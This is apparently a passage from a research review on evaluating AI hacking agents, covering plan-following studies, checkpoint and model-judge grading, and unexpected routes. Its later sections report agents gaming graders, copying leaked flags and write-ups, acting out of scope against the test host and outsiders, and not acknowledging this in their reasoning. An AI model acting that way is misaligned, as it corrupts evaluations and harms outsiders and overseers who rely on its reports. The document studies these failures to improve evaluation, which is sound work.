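Other work covers parts of the problem. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests what agents do after they have gained access, but according to its limitations section, it doesn't model defenders who keep adapting to an attack. Outside security, *When Tools Fail* (2026) tests replanning by making tools fail in different ways across tasks of increasing structural complexity. Evaluators could use much of that design in a simulated network.

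### Comparing a stated plan with the next moves

Evaluators can also ask an agent for its plan and then watch what it does. It is most useful to ask what the agent expects its next move to reveal and what it will do if that prediction is wrong. Comparing the answers with the results would give a count of right and wrong predictions, which AISI's summary of the Zero Energy runs lacked. Because asking might itself prompt the agent to plan, evaluators should leave the questions out of some runs.

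Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared agents' plans with their actions on web browsing, programming and simulated household tasks. Three models each wrote a plan, then worked in an ordinary step-by-step loop. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, the agent carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order in 12% to 68% of runs. This share was lower for longer plans. For DeepSeek V4 on one set of web tasks, it fell from 73% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans of more than ten steps.

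Some of that fall is expected, because longer plans give an agent more chances to depart from them. An agent that keeps to each step 90% of the time would complete 73% of three-step plans in order but only 31% of eleven-step plans. The reported fall is steeper, so agents seem to have departed from long plans more often than a constant error rate would explain. But the measure treats every departure alike, including sensible ones, such as a courier abandoning her plan to take the lift when she learns it is broken. To assess understanding, evaluators would need to check whether departures followed new information.

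In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied how closely programming agents followed plans given in the prompt, across 21,120 runs. They hoped that compliance would help distinguish strategic reasoning from memorised solutions, since an agent that already knows the fix has little reason to reproduce the bug first. Compliance turned out to be an ambiguous signal. It averaged 13% lower on a newer set of tasks that they consider harder and less exposed to memorisation. If recall were the main reason for skipping steps, compliance should have been higher there. The researchers suggest that the standard plan was less useful for the harder tasks.

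They also found that agents without a plan fell back on workflows learned in training. An orderly sequence from reconnaissance to objective may therefore come from training, and doesn't by itself show that an agent planned that particular attack.

These large comparisons don't cover hacking, and it isn't clear whether anyone has published a controlled version for cyber tasks. Some individual cases are suggestive, such as the agent in Koyalwar's audit that repeatedly named the right technique and then did something else. But we can't tell from one run whether the agent had a plan and failed to follow it, or never had a plan and only mentioned the technique in passing.

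### What behaviour cannot settle

Suppose an agent solves disguised puzzles, gives up familiar attacks when they stop working, recovers quickly from a blocked route and predicts what its moves will reveal. Passing all these tests would be strong evidence of understanding as defined above, because that definition is largely about how an agent copes with change. But it would not show how the model chooses its moves. One model might plan several moves ahead before acting, while another might choose each move separately, using habits from training that are broad enough to produce the same route. With enough such habits, the second could behave identically to the first on every test that anyone has thought to run.

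Reading a model's reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty of telling search from understanding, because the reasoning is also output and may leave out what mattered. When Lu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to summarise its attempts at a number puzzle, it listed only a small part of what it had tried. An agent's account of its own plan could be just as incomplete.

Telling the two models apart would require evidence from inside them. Researchers might look for a representation of a later move in a model's internal activity before it makes the earlier ones, then alter that representation and see whether the route changes. Evaluators who only want to know what an agent could do to an unfamiliar network don't need this evidence, since both models would be equally dangerous there.

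A failed attack is even weaker evidence than a successful one about whether a model can plan, because a poor harness, a small budget or a target that didn't require a plan can hide that ability. An evaluator has to vary all three before concluding that the model lacks it.

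## Scoring runs by outcome, checkpoint and alternative route

Evaluators who record hundreds of runs can't study each one closely, so they reduce most runs to a score. Different graders can score the same run very differently, especially if the agent left the intended route.

An outcome grader checks only the final flag or the final state of the target. A checkpoint grader gives partial credit for intermediate results, such as a foothold on a particular machine. It can add up the checkpoints an agent reached or record only the furthest one. A graph grader compares the run with a map of several known routes. A model judge is a language model that reads the trajectory and scores it against written criteria. Evaluators also use model judges to decide whether an agent reached a checkpoint.

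| Grader | Input | Rule | Output | Unexpected route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Final flag or state | Check for a match | 0 or 1 | Full credit |
| Checkpoint sum | Trajectory and list of checkpoints | Count those reached | A fraction | Credit only for checkpoints it shares with the list |
| Furthest checkpoint | Trajectory and ordered list | Find the last one reached | A fraction | Credit for everything it skipped |
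| Graph | Trajectory and map of known routes | Match the run to the best-fitting route | A fraction of that route | Full credit if the map includes it |
| Model judge | Trajectory and written criteria | A model decides how well the run meets them | Verdicts or a score | Depends on the criteria and the judge |

### One run, four scores

Suppose the intended route through a network has ten checkpoints, the last of which is the objective. Agent A reaches the first three, makes two moves outside that route, and arrives at the objective. Agent B follows the intended route and gets stuck after checkpoint 7.

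| Grader | Agent A (succeeds) | Agent B (fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Checkpoint sum | 4/10 | 7/10 |
| Furthest checkpoint | 10/10 | 7/10 |
| Graph that lists A's route | 6/6 | 7/10 |

A's route has six parts: the three shared checkpoints, the two unlisted moves and the objective. If nobody had added this route to the map, the graph grader would also have given A 4/10.

The checkpoint sum ranks the agent that failed above the one that succeeded. It accurately records which of the designers' listed results each agent achieved, since agent A never showed that it could get through checkpoints 4 to 9. But it is misleading as a measure of how close each agent came to breaking in, and most people would read a figure like the average of 22 out of 32 steps on The Last Ones that way.

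The furthest-checkpoint rule ranks A higher, but it assumes that an agent at a late checkpoint could have reached all the earlier ones. An agent that finds the flag exposed scores 10/10 without attacking anything. Another might find the credential for checkpoint 8 in its first few minutes, never find a machine to use it on, and still score 8/10.

Failed runs are hard to score with a graph grader because they can match more than one route. Suppose Agent C stops after checkpoint 3, where the two routes divide. It has completed 3/10 of one route and 3/6 of the other. If the grader uses the higher fraction, adding a short route to the graph raises the scores of failed runs whose agents never noticed that route.

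Evaluators can guarantee that every success scores higher than every failure by giving the objective more weight than all the other checkpoints combined. With a weight of 10 for the objective and 1 for each of the other nine checkpoints, A scores 13/19 (68%) and B scores 7/19 (37%). A still scores less than an agent that reaches the same objective by the intended route.

### Subtasks and milestones

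Two benchmarks from 2024 introduced much of this partial credit to hacking tests. In *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), an agent answered a series of questions about the intended route, and the last answer was always the flag. The agent had five rounds of commands and one attempt at an answer for each question. In the published example, GPT-4o got one of the earlier questions wrong but still found the flag, and scored 4/5.

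Each of the top three models led on a different measure. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the most questions correctly (46.8%) but found the flag in only 10% of the tasks without the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the most flags without the questions (17.5%), and GPT-4o found the most with them (also 17.5%). With 40 tasks, the difference between 10% and 17.5% is only three tasks, so the rankings by flags found are uncertain.

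The questions also give the agent hints. An agent asked to name the file containing the insecure code learns that such a file exists and matters. It no longer has to work out where to look next, so its score is weak evidence of which route it would have chosen without the questions.

In *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) let the agent work uninterrupted and checked its log afterwards. They divided 33 tasks into milestones, and GPT-4o looked for each one in the log, with a person able to correct its mistakes. They worded the milestones generally, so that an agent could obtain a credential with any suitable tool. They also listed the fewest commands in one efficient solution to each task, but noted that other solutions might be correct.

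The autonomous agent solved 21% of the tasks and reached an average of 39% of the milestones in those it failed. That average depends partly on how finely the designers divided each task. One milestone counts for 33% of the shortest task, which has three milestones, but only 8% of the longest, which has 13.

Milestones are more useful for locating failures. On the 11 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, the agent always found the target machine but completed the next stage, reconnaissance and access, only 55% of the time.

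### DeepRed and the single-route assumption

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a newer checkpoint benchmark. It uses ten easy to moderate CTF tasks and derives its checkpoints from public write-ups of how people solved them. A checkpoint is a result, such as recovering a credential, and the agent may use any tool to achieve it. The score is the share of checkpoints completed.

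The researchers tested ten models, running each three times per task with a limit of 60 actions per run. The best, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged 35%, the next best 22%, and the weakest 5%. These figures are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because the researchers excluded expensive models to save money and current frontier models are far stronger. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has a perfect record on Zero Energy.

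DeepRed remains useful as a study of grading. Four people graded 60 trajectories, with two people assigned to each. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers compared pairs of graders using Cohen's kappa, which has the same reference points:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often two graders agreed and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would have agreed by chance. If each grader passes 30% of the checkpoints, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.72 would mean they agreed on about 88% of the verdicts.

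People initially took several hours to grade a trajectory, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues automated the work. One model summarised the trajectory, and a second judged the summary. The best pair was Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. Its kappa with the human graders was 0.72, compared with an average of 0.78 between the graders themselves. The researchers chose this pair from 12 using the same trajectories, so 0.72 is probably slightly too high.

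The judges' kappa depended heavily on the choice of summariser. Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa fell to 0.38 with summaries by GPT 4.1 Nano and to −0.26 with summaries by Grok 4.1 Fast. All four judges scored below zero with Grok's summaries. Missing evidence alone wouldn't explain the negative scores, because a judge that saw no evidence and failed every checkpoint would get a kappa of exactly 0. The summaries probably misled the judges, unless something else in the pipeline was broken.

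Good agreement shows that graders apply a list of checkpoints consistently, but not that the list is fair. Two careful graders would both give Agent A 4/10. Their kappa could be a perfect 1, and A would still rank below an agent that failed.

In DeepRed, Al-Kaswan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each task has a single solution path, although they acknowledge that a write-up may describe only one of several. For tasks with several paths, they recommend a separate sequence of checkpoints for each. They saw no such cases in their manual grading.

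The manual grading is weak evidence that no other routes exist. It covered only three models, and in preliminary tests no agent captured the final flag in any of the ten tasks. Agents that seldom get far have few chances to find another route. A stronger model might find one the first time it solved a task, and it would then lose credit for the checkpoints it skipped.

The checkpoint sum also doesn't show whether an agent repeated itself. Al-Kaswan and colleagues observed that some agents kept repeating the same failing commands, while others started over several times, and that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 actions. An agent that reaches checkpoint 3 and gives up gets the same score as one that reaches it and spends the next 40 actions on a command that has already failed, although the two problems need different fixes.

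### BraceGreen and alternative commands

In *Towards Knowledge Graph-Grounded Evaluation of Agentic LLMs on Cybersecurity Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Schlör, Bohn and colleagues (2026) used BraceGreen, a graph grader, to map the solutions to seven CTF machines, with 112 steps in total. Each step in the graph has a goal, a standard command, the expected result and any earlier results it depends on. Alternative commands for the same goal branch off from the standard one. The researchers ran the commands on live machines to confirm they worked, which took two to three hours per machine.

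The grader's single-path protocol compares the agent's answer only with the standard solution, while its match-alternatives protocol accepts any listed alternative. In both, a model judge decides whether the answer is equivalent, so the wording doesn't have to match.

Schlör and colleagues asked an agent running on GPT-5.1 to predict the next step in three ways. It scored 0.72 for the goal, 0.62 for the result it needed and 0.60 for the command. They suggest that the agent was better at strategy than at carrying it out. That may be true, but a goal is also broader than a command, so a vague answer is more likely to match it. They report one score for each kind of prediction and don't compare the two protocols, so it isn't clear how much the alternatives raised the scores.

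The agent completed none of the seven machines end to end. This result adds little information beyond the step scores, because the machines average 16 steps and the chance of failing grows with each one. An agent with an independent 72% chance of completing each step would complete all 16 only about once in 190 attempts.

BraceGreen is limited as a way of grading unexpected routes because its alternatives are mostly other tools for the same step, such as a different program for downloading the same file. An agent that found a way to do without the file would have no place on the graph. Schlör and colleagues asked a language model to suggest more alternatives, but many of its suggestions were trivial or wouldn't have worked. They also acknowledge that their graphs are mostly linear, and they plan to allow independent steps in any order.

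Second, BraceGreen gives the agent the correct answer to each step before moving on to the next. One difficult step therefore can't hide the agent's ability on later steps, as it did in Cooling Tower. But the agent can't follow a different route of its own. If Agent A proposed its first unlisted move at step 4, the judge would mark it wrong, and BraceGreen would give A the intended answer and continue from there. The final score would measure how well A predicts the next step in someone else's solution.

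The verdicts are also uncertain because GPT-5.1 was both the agent and the judge, and Schlör and colleagues haven't yet compared its verdicts with those of human experts.

### Verified task chains

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) let agents act on a live Windows network and verified each stage during the run. They wrote two attack scenarios, one with nine tasks and one with ten, and specified the evidence that would prove each task complete, such as the contents of a protected file. A model judge gave credit for a task only when it found that evidence.

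The agents worked in three modes. In the first, they received the experts' list of tasks. In the second, they wrote their own list and their own criteria for success. In the third, they received only the objective and had to explore the network and plan everything themselves.

One run in the second mode was a real counterpart to Agent A's. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 planned tasks. It failed to obtain an administrator's credentials, the remaining task, but found another way to the protected file and read it. Mamun and colleagues list the run as 19 out of 20 in one table and as a 100% success in another, with a note that the success was atypical. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the run had narrowly failed.

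In the third mode of the same scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5's best run completed 16 of 20 tasks, or 80%, but still failed because the agent never got access to the final target.

Scores in the second mode are hard to compare because the agents chose how many tasks to set themselves. In the first scenario, Gemini 3 Pro completed 5 of its 9 tasks (56%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10 of its 20 (50%). Gemini's higher percentage may only reflect its shorter list. With the experts' list, all five models had the same nine tasks, and three completed them all. But the experts had already chosen the route, so those scores mostly measure how well the agents could carry out a given plan.

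For runs that used the experts' list, the researchers checked every one of the judge's verdicts against the logs and confirmed that the verdicts matched the criteria. They didn't do this for the other two modes, in which an agent is more likely to take an unexpected route. They also describe the judge as prone to rejecting good evidence and accepting weak evidence. The agent and the judge in each run used the same model, so both could have misread an output in the same way.

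All the published results are the best of several runs, so they show what the agents could sometimes do. They also don't show a lot of the retrying. In one run, the agent needed nine attempts, 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens to complete a single task, and it received the same credit as if it had succeeded immediately. Mamun and colleagues recommend reporting retries alongside success rates.

### Judges that score the whole run

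CTFJudge gives the judge much more discretion. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare each run with one expert write-up of the same puzzle and score the run on six factors: understanding of the weakness, thoroughness of reconnaissance, method of attack, technical accuracy, efficiency and adaptability. The overall score is their equally weighted average.

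On a set of 50 CTF tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 24, but Pro got the higher average score from the judge. Shao and colleagues conclude that Pro's reasoning was more structured and closer to a human's, and that solve counts don't reflect such differences. But the judge's score measures how closely a run resembles one expert's solution, so Flash may have lost marks for solving puzzles in ways the expert hadn't written down. Grading the same runs against several write-ups would help show which explanation is right.

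In the conference version of their paper, Shao and colleagues found that successful runs scored much higher than failed ones on method, efficiency and adaptability. But the judge was given a summary of each run that included the outcome, so an agent's failure may have affected how the judge scored its approach. They also don't report any comparison between the judge and human graders.

*PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) grades agents using a tree of requirements that ends in yes-or-no questions, each with a weight. Some questions concern objectives, such as gaining control of a particular account. Others concern operational security, meaning how carefully the agent behaved, or tradecraft, which includes whether it tried several techniques before giving up. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it.

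A grader like this can give partial credit for an unexpected route. Agent A would fail any question about an intermediate step it skipped, but it could still pass the questions about reaching the objective and staying within the permitted scope. The designers set the weights that determine how much the skipped steps lower the score.

Caldwell and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on three trajectories, all from an agent running on GPT-4.1 in a five-machine practice network. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts. F1 penalizes both missed and mistaken passes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 for objectives but only 0.50 for operational security. GPT-4.1 scored lower overall but reached 0.88 for operational security, so a team might reasonably use different judges for different questions. Three runs on one network are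 too few to show how well the judges would handle other routes or networks.

One of the judges' errors involved a requirement in the tree that the agent avoid repeating scans for information it already had. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, marked one run as failing this requirement because the agent hadn't scanned enough. Caldwell and colleagues corrected such errors by wording the requirements more precisely.

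Another error came from judges that read too little of the run. Some open models, when asked whether the agent had left a forbidden account alone, checked only a handful of its more than one hundred tool calls, found no sign of the account and passed the run. A judge has to search the whole trajectory to confirm that something never happened, while one example is enough to confirm that it did. Evaluators should be especially wary when a model judge reports that an agent on an unfamiliar route did nothing forbidden.

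### Partial credit without a fixed route

General advice on testing agents favours grading results. Anthropic warns against checking that an agent followed a set sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise recommends against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks. Anthropic also recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, which seems to conflict with this advice, since a list of checkpoints describes a route.

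The two recommendations are compatible if every checkpoint lies on all the known routes. In the worked example, the intended route and A's route share checkpoints 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the grader counts only those, both routes score 4/4. However, the score is then less detailed, because an agent that gets stuck after checkpoint 9 scores 3/4, the same as one that gets stuck after checkpoint 3.

Evaluators could use the shared checkpoints to compare agents and keep the full list to see where each agent stopped. They would need to revise the shared list whenever an agent found a route that skipped a checkpoint on it.

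Using an outcome grader and a checkpoint sum together is also an easy way to find unexpected routes. If a run scores 1 on outcome but 4/10 on checkpoints, either the agent bypassed much of the intended route or the checkpoint grader made a mistake. A person should read the trajectory in both cases. Anthropic recommends reading trajectories partly to find out whether a grader has rejected a valid solution.

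This method detects alternative routes only in runs that succeed. An agent that leaves the intended route after checkpoint 3, gets most of the way along a better one and runs out of tokens will score 0 for outcome and 3/10 for checkpoints, which looks like an ordinary failure. Evaluators would have to read a sample of the failed runs to find such cases.

### Whether to reward short routes

Some graders also give credit for efficiency. It makes up one sixth of the CTFJudge score and is part of the formula for success weighted by path length. There are reasonable arguments for this. A short route costs less to run, and an agent that consistently finds one may be planning well. A grader that ignores length also gives a purposeful attack the same score as an aimless one that succeeds by luck.

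Capability and efficiency are different quantities, and a score that combines them can hide both. Suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of runs by a route twice as long as necessary, and another succeeds in 50% by the shortest route. Weighted by path length, the first scores 0.45 and the second 0.50, so the second ranks higher even though the first is more likely to break into a network. A reader also can't tell from the combined score whether an agent got 0.45 because it failed often or because it took detours.

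The same problem arises when efficiency is one factor among several. If an agent scores 0.9 on five of CTFJudge's six factors and 0.3 on efficiency, its average is 0.8. An agent that scores 0.8 on all six gets the same average, although the first agent is better on every factor except efficiency.

Mamun and colleagues argue for scores that adjust for efficiency, using two autonomous runs on the second scenario as their example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10 of 20 tasks in 59 minutes with 205,000 tokens, while Claude Opus 4.5 completed 7 of 20 in 101 minutes with 982,000 tokens. Time and token use are worth knowing, but a combined score would add nothing to these figures, because they already show that Sonnet completed more tasks in less time and with fewer tokens.

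Scoring agents by token use could also create a new distortion. One such measure divides the share of tasks completed by the share of a 45,000-token budget used. An agent that completed all nine tasks in the first scenario with 129,000 tokens would score about 0.35, while one that completed a single easy task with 4,500 tokens and then stopped would score about 1.1. Developers who trained or selected agents by this measure would favour those that gave up early.

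Whether a shorter route is better also depends on the purpose of the test. Companies hire penetration testers to find as many weaknesses as possible, so some of PentestJudge's tradecraft requirements reward an agent for continuing to look after its first success. A CTF player has no reason to keep looking, so the same extra steps could be wasteful in a CTF.

A short route matters more when defenders are watching. Evaluators could account for this by putting working detection in the network and ending the run when it catches the agent. An agent that took a long, noisy route would then fail more often, and an outcome grader alone would record the difference. This would be better than deducting points for every extra move, which would require evaluators to guess how much each one increases the risk of getting caught.

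For most other tests, evaluators can report success, progress and resource use separately. Zhang and colleagues recorded tokens and time separately from the Cybench score, and Anthropic suggests tracking the number of turns, tool calls and tokens. Evaluators should also report the number of moves and the length of the shortest known route. Readers interested in resource use can then combine the figures however they like, while the success rate remains available to those mainly concerned with danger.

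## Deciding whether an unexpected route counts

An agent that reaches the objective by an unplanned route may have found a better attack than the designers did, or it may have found a mistake in the test. To tell which, evaluators need to consider both the route and what the test is meant to measure, so the same route can count in one test but not in another.

Suppose a task asks an agent to take a web server offline by exploiting one particular weakness, and the agent overloads the server instead. The run should count if the evaluators claim to measure whether agents can take servers offline, but not if they claim to measure whether agents can exploit known weaknesses.

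### Four kinds of unexpected route

The courier could stray from the official route to the archive in several ways. She could enter through an unlocked side door, pick up a copy of the file that the organisers of the exercise had left in the lobby by mistake, or bring back an empty folder with the right label, because nobody will open it. She could also break into the office next door, which the organisers had told her to leave alone.

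These correspond to four kinds of unexpected route in a cyber test. A route belongs to a kind if the answer to the question beside that kind is yes.

| Kind | Test |
|---|---|
| Legitimate alternative | Would the route also work on a real target of this type, and does it take the ability the test claims to measure? |
| Leaked answer | Does the route depend on information that a real attacker in this position wouldn't have? |
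| Grader gaming | Would an expert who saw everything the agent did say that it hadn't done the task? |
| Out-of-scope action | Did the agent use a source, or act on a system or person, that the rules excluded? |

Legitimate alternatives turn up even in carefully designed contests. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, most of the CTF solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found in 2024 were shortcuts the organisers hadn't foreseen. In one challenge, a simple programming technique worked, though the organisers seem to have thought the puzzle required an advanced one. OpenAI counted these solves, as a contest would have. But a puzzle labelled professional-level may then have taken much less skill, so evaluators should judge difficulty by the easiest known route.

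Leaked answers are harder to identify because real organisations also leave credentials in the wrong places. A password in a file on the target machine is a fair find if an employee could plausibly have left it there, but a flag in the test's setup file isn't, because no company has such a file. Whether the exposed credentials in Koyalwar's audit were fair finds therefore depends on where the agents found them.

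Out-of-scope actions differ from the rest because they concern the agent's conduct, whatever the run shows about its abilities. In an early example from 2024, a fault kept the target of a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge from starting, and o1-preview got the flag through the computer running the test. An agent could also exploit a weakness as the designers intended and attack an excluded system in the same run. That run would be evidence of both the skill and a breach, so evaluators need to record a verdict on each. They also need to check failed runs, since an agent can break the rules without gaining anything.

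Whether an unexpected route counts can also depend on which conclusion evaluators want to draw. For example, the unintended foothold in Zero Energy undermines only conclusions about gaining initial access.

### CAISI's review of its past runs

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, searched the trajectories of its earlier evaluations for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what evaluators want the task to measure and how they implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement.

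Solution contamination occurs when a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. Grader gaming occurs when a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without fulfilling the spirit of the task. Because solution contamination happens during the test, it can affect even a task too new to have been in the model's training data.

The model's intentions don't matter under this definition. As CAISI's *Background* explains, an unintended solution spoils the measurement whether or not the model understood that the evaluators wouldn't want it. An agent that reads an exposed flag by accident gives the evaluators as little evidence of skill as one that went looking for it.

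CAISI had too many trajectories for people to read, so it had three language models review each one, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). The models were given a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and a description of the intended solution. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating. The models may have missed other cases, so the resulting rates are lower bounds.

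On Cybench, agents searched the internet for write-ups of the puzzles they were trying to solve. CAISI found that three of GPT-5's solves and one of o3's depended on such a lookup, and it found no such solves by the other models it checked. These four made up 0.3% of the Cybench runs. The effect on one model's score could be larger, because three extra solves in a single pass through Cybench's 40 tasks would raise the score by 7.5 percentage points.

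The rate was much higher, 4.8%, on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which agents exploit known weaknesses in real web software. The grader checked whether the agent had caused a particular effect on the target, such as making it unresponsive. Several models caused the effect without using the intended weakness, in some cases by overloading the server. GPT-4o, one of the weaker models in the review, was among them, so these routes didn't necessarily require much skill. Different models also found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests the problem lay more in the tasks than in any one model.

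Attempts were far more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On CVE-Bench, some models edited their own copy of the target's code to make it easier to attack, which had no effect on the real target. Some of these attempts are hardly sinister, since an agent that has run out of ideas may as well guess if wrong answers aren't penalized.

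AISI found the same tendency in newer models. Its July 2026 report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, says every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. This isn't comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, because that figure covers only successful solves, while AISI counts any action that is out of scope or against the rules, even if it fails.

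Evaluators can't rely on agents to report this behaviour. When AISI asked about it, the models didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left it out of their written reasoning too. AISI therefore reads trajectories by hand before publishing a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in the results it reports. No evaluator could say much more than that, because they can't count cheating they haven't detected.

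### Live contests and leftover progress

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) showed in *CTFusion* how much internet access can inflate a score. They gave an existing hacking agent a web search tool and tested it on 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, which draws on contests held between 2017 and 2023. Its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%.

The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed someone's write-up. In one run, the agent downloaded the benchmark's own software and read the flag from it. The rise in the success rate amounts to 62 extra solves across the three models that attempted each puzzle, so cheating could account for all of it. Lee and colleagues object only to finding a solution to the same puzzle. They accept web search itself because human contestants routinely look up techniques.

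They also tried to measure how much of the ordinary agent's success, without web search, came from memory. When told to use only its own reasoning, the agent solved 35 of 360 puzzles across two models, down from 49. They attribute much of the difference to remembered solutions, but if the puzzles were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The instruction may also have discouraged the agent from using general knowledge, and a model may not be able to ignore a solution it has memorised.

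CTFusion avoids published solutions by entering agents in live contests, whose puzzles nobody has written up yet. All the agents share one team account, so the experiment adds only one team to the public scoreboard. Software between the agents and the contest forwards only the first correct flag for each puzzle. It also shows each agent only its own progress, so a puzzle one agent has solved still looks unsolved to the others.

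In five live contests, success averaged 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. The live puzzles may have been harder, so the difference doesn't measure cheating. The rates are also out of date, because the models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Evaluators can't reuse a live contest's puzzles for next year's model because the puzzles would no longer be new, and a higher score in a later contest may mean only that its puzzles were easier. To compare the models fairly, evaluators could enter an older model alongside the new one in each contest. Live contests also don't prevent other unexpected routes, since their organisers can overlook shortcuts, as the organisers of o1-preview's puzzles did.

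Answers can also leak from one run to the next. One model tested by Sperisen and colleagues saved time and money by using progress another model had left behind. The researchers see a real danger in this, because agents may be able to exploit systems whose owners haven't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. To measure this ability, an evaluator could leave traces of an intruder on one copy of the target and compare the results with those on a clean copy.

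### Whether a real attacker would care

Real attackers will use any route that works, whether or not a system's designers had it in mind, which is a good reason to give agents full credit for legitimate alternatives. That reason doesn't apply to routes that exist only inside the test, such as a published walkthrough or a flawed grader. A company's network has neither, so an agent that succeeds by using one has shown little about what it could do to the company.

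Overloading a server is a less clear case, because a real attacker could do that too. Evaluators can report it as the ability to take a poorly protected server offline. Reporting it as skill at exploiting known weaknesses could mislead a company that is deciding how urgently to fix those weaknesses.

Blocking everything a cheat might use could make an agent look less capable than it is. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation or consult a public database of factored numbers. A human attacker would have all of these aids. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that CAISI's coding tests will now run offline, while its cyber tests will allow software installation and a list of approved sites.

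Out-of-scope actions strengthen the objection in one respect, because criminals don't respect the scope of a test and an agent that leaves it may be more dangerous than its score suggests. Evaluators can't let agents harm outsiders for the sake of realism, but they can simulate the outsiders. In September 2026, AISI reported simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

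### Unsolvable and misdescribed tasks

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's challenges acted against outsiders. An error in the prompt had led some of them to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the task's scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and transgressive solutions. But the error can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs acted the same way even though they had the instructions they needed.

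A broken task could have this effect even if it didn't change the agent's inclinations. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of trying something out of scope in each hour of work. If it solves the task in five hours, the chance that it goes out of scope at least once is about 10%. If the task has no solution and the agent keeps going for 50 hours, the chance is about 64%. The real effect is probably larger, because an agent that has used up its legitimate ideas has mainly illegitimate ones left.

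A broken task also distorts the scores. If a task has no legitimate solution, only a shortcut can earn credit, and an agent that respects the limits always gets zero. A misdescribed task can have the same effect if its stated scope excludes the route that works. CAISI similarly notes that loopholes in general effectively penalize the models that stay closest to what the evaluators wanted.

CAISI cites a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that deliberately built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that any success had to be a cheat. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. But AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating in its cyber tests, and thinks that how developers train a model matters a great deal.

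Before treating a long detour as evidence about planning, evaluators should confirm that the task was solvable under the rules as the agent read them. They can't assume this even for well-known benchmarks. Lee and colleagues found problems in 26 of NYU CTF Bench's 210 puzzles, including missing files and incomplete materials. When an AISI test was accidentally made impossible, one model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert.

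After the July incident, AISI added checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that the intended route works. It is building finer network controls into its ranges and will require evaluators to justify internet access, which it previously allowed by default. General security monitoring had detected the incident only after the fact. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run.

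AISI hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people and organisations, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Clearer rules should help, but AISI now wants evaluators to assume that a capable agent may try to exceed its remit, and to limit in advance what it could do.

### Four ways to score the run

Once evaluators know what an unexpected route shows, they can give the run full credit, credit it separately, void it, or repair the task and run it again. They would face this choice if, for example, an agent attempted 100 tasks once each and passed 40, but a review found that 10 of the passes depended on leaked answers.

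| Treatment of the 10 runs | Reported success |
|---|---|
| Full credit | 40% |
| Separate credit | 30% by the tested skill, 10% by leaked answers |
| Void | 30 of 90, or 33% |
| Repair and rerun | Between 30% and 40%, if the other 90 results stay the same |

A legitimate alternative route should get full credit. If the evaluators use a graph grader, they should also add the new route to the graph. In this example, full credit would overstate what the agent had shown, because using leaked answers doesn't demonstrate the tested skill.

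Separate credit is better when a route demonstrates a real ability that the test wasn't designed to measure, such as overloading a server or using what an intruder left behind. It also works for runs that combine a valid solution with a breach of the rules, because readers can see both results and evaluators don't have to decide how much to lower the skill score for the breach.

Voiding a run leaves open whether the agent could have succeeded without the leak. An agent that comes across the flag in its first few minutes has no reason to continue, so its run doesn't show what it would have done without the flag. Counting the run as a failure, which would give 30% here, assumes the agent would have failed without the leak.

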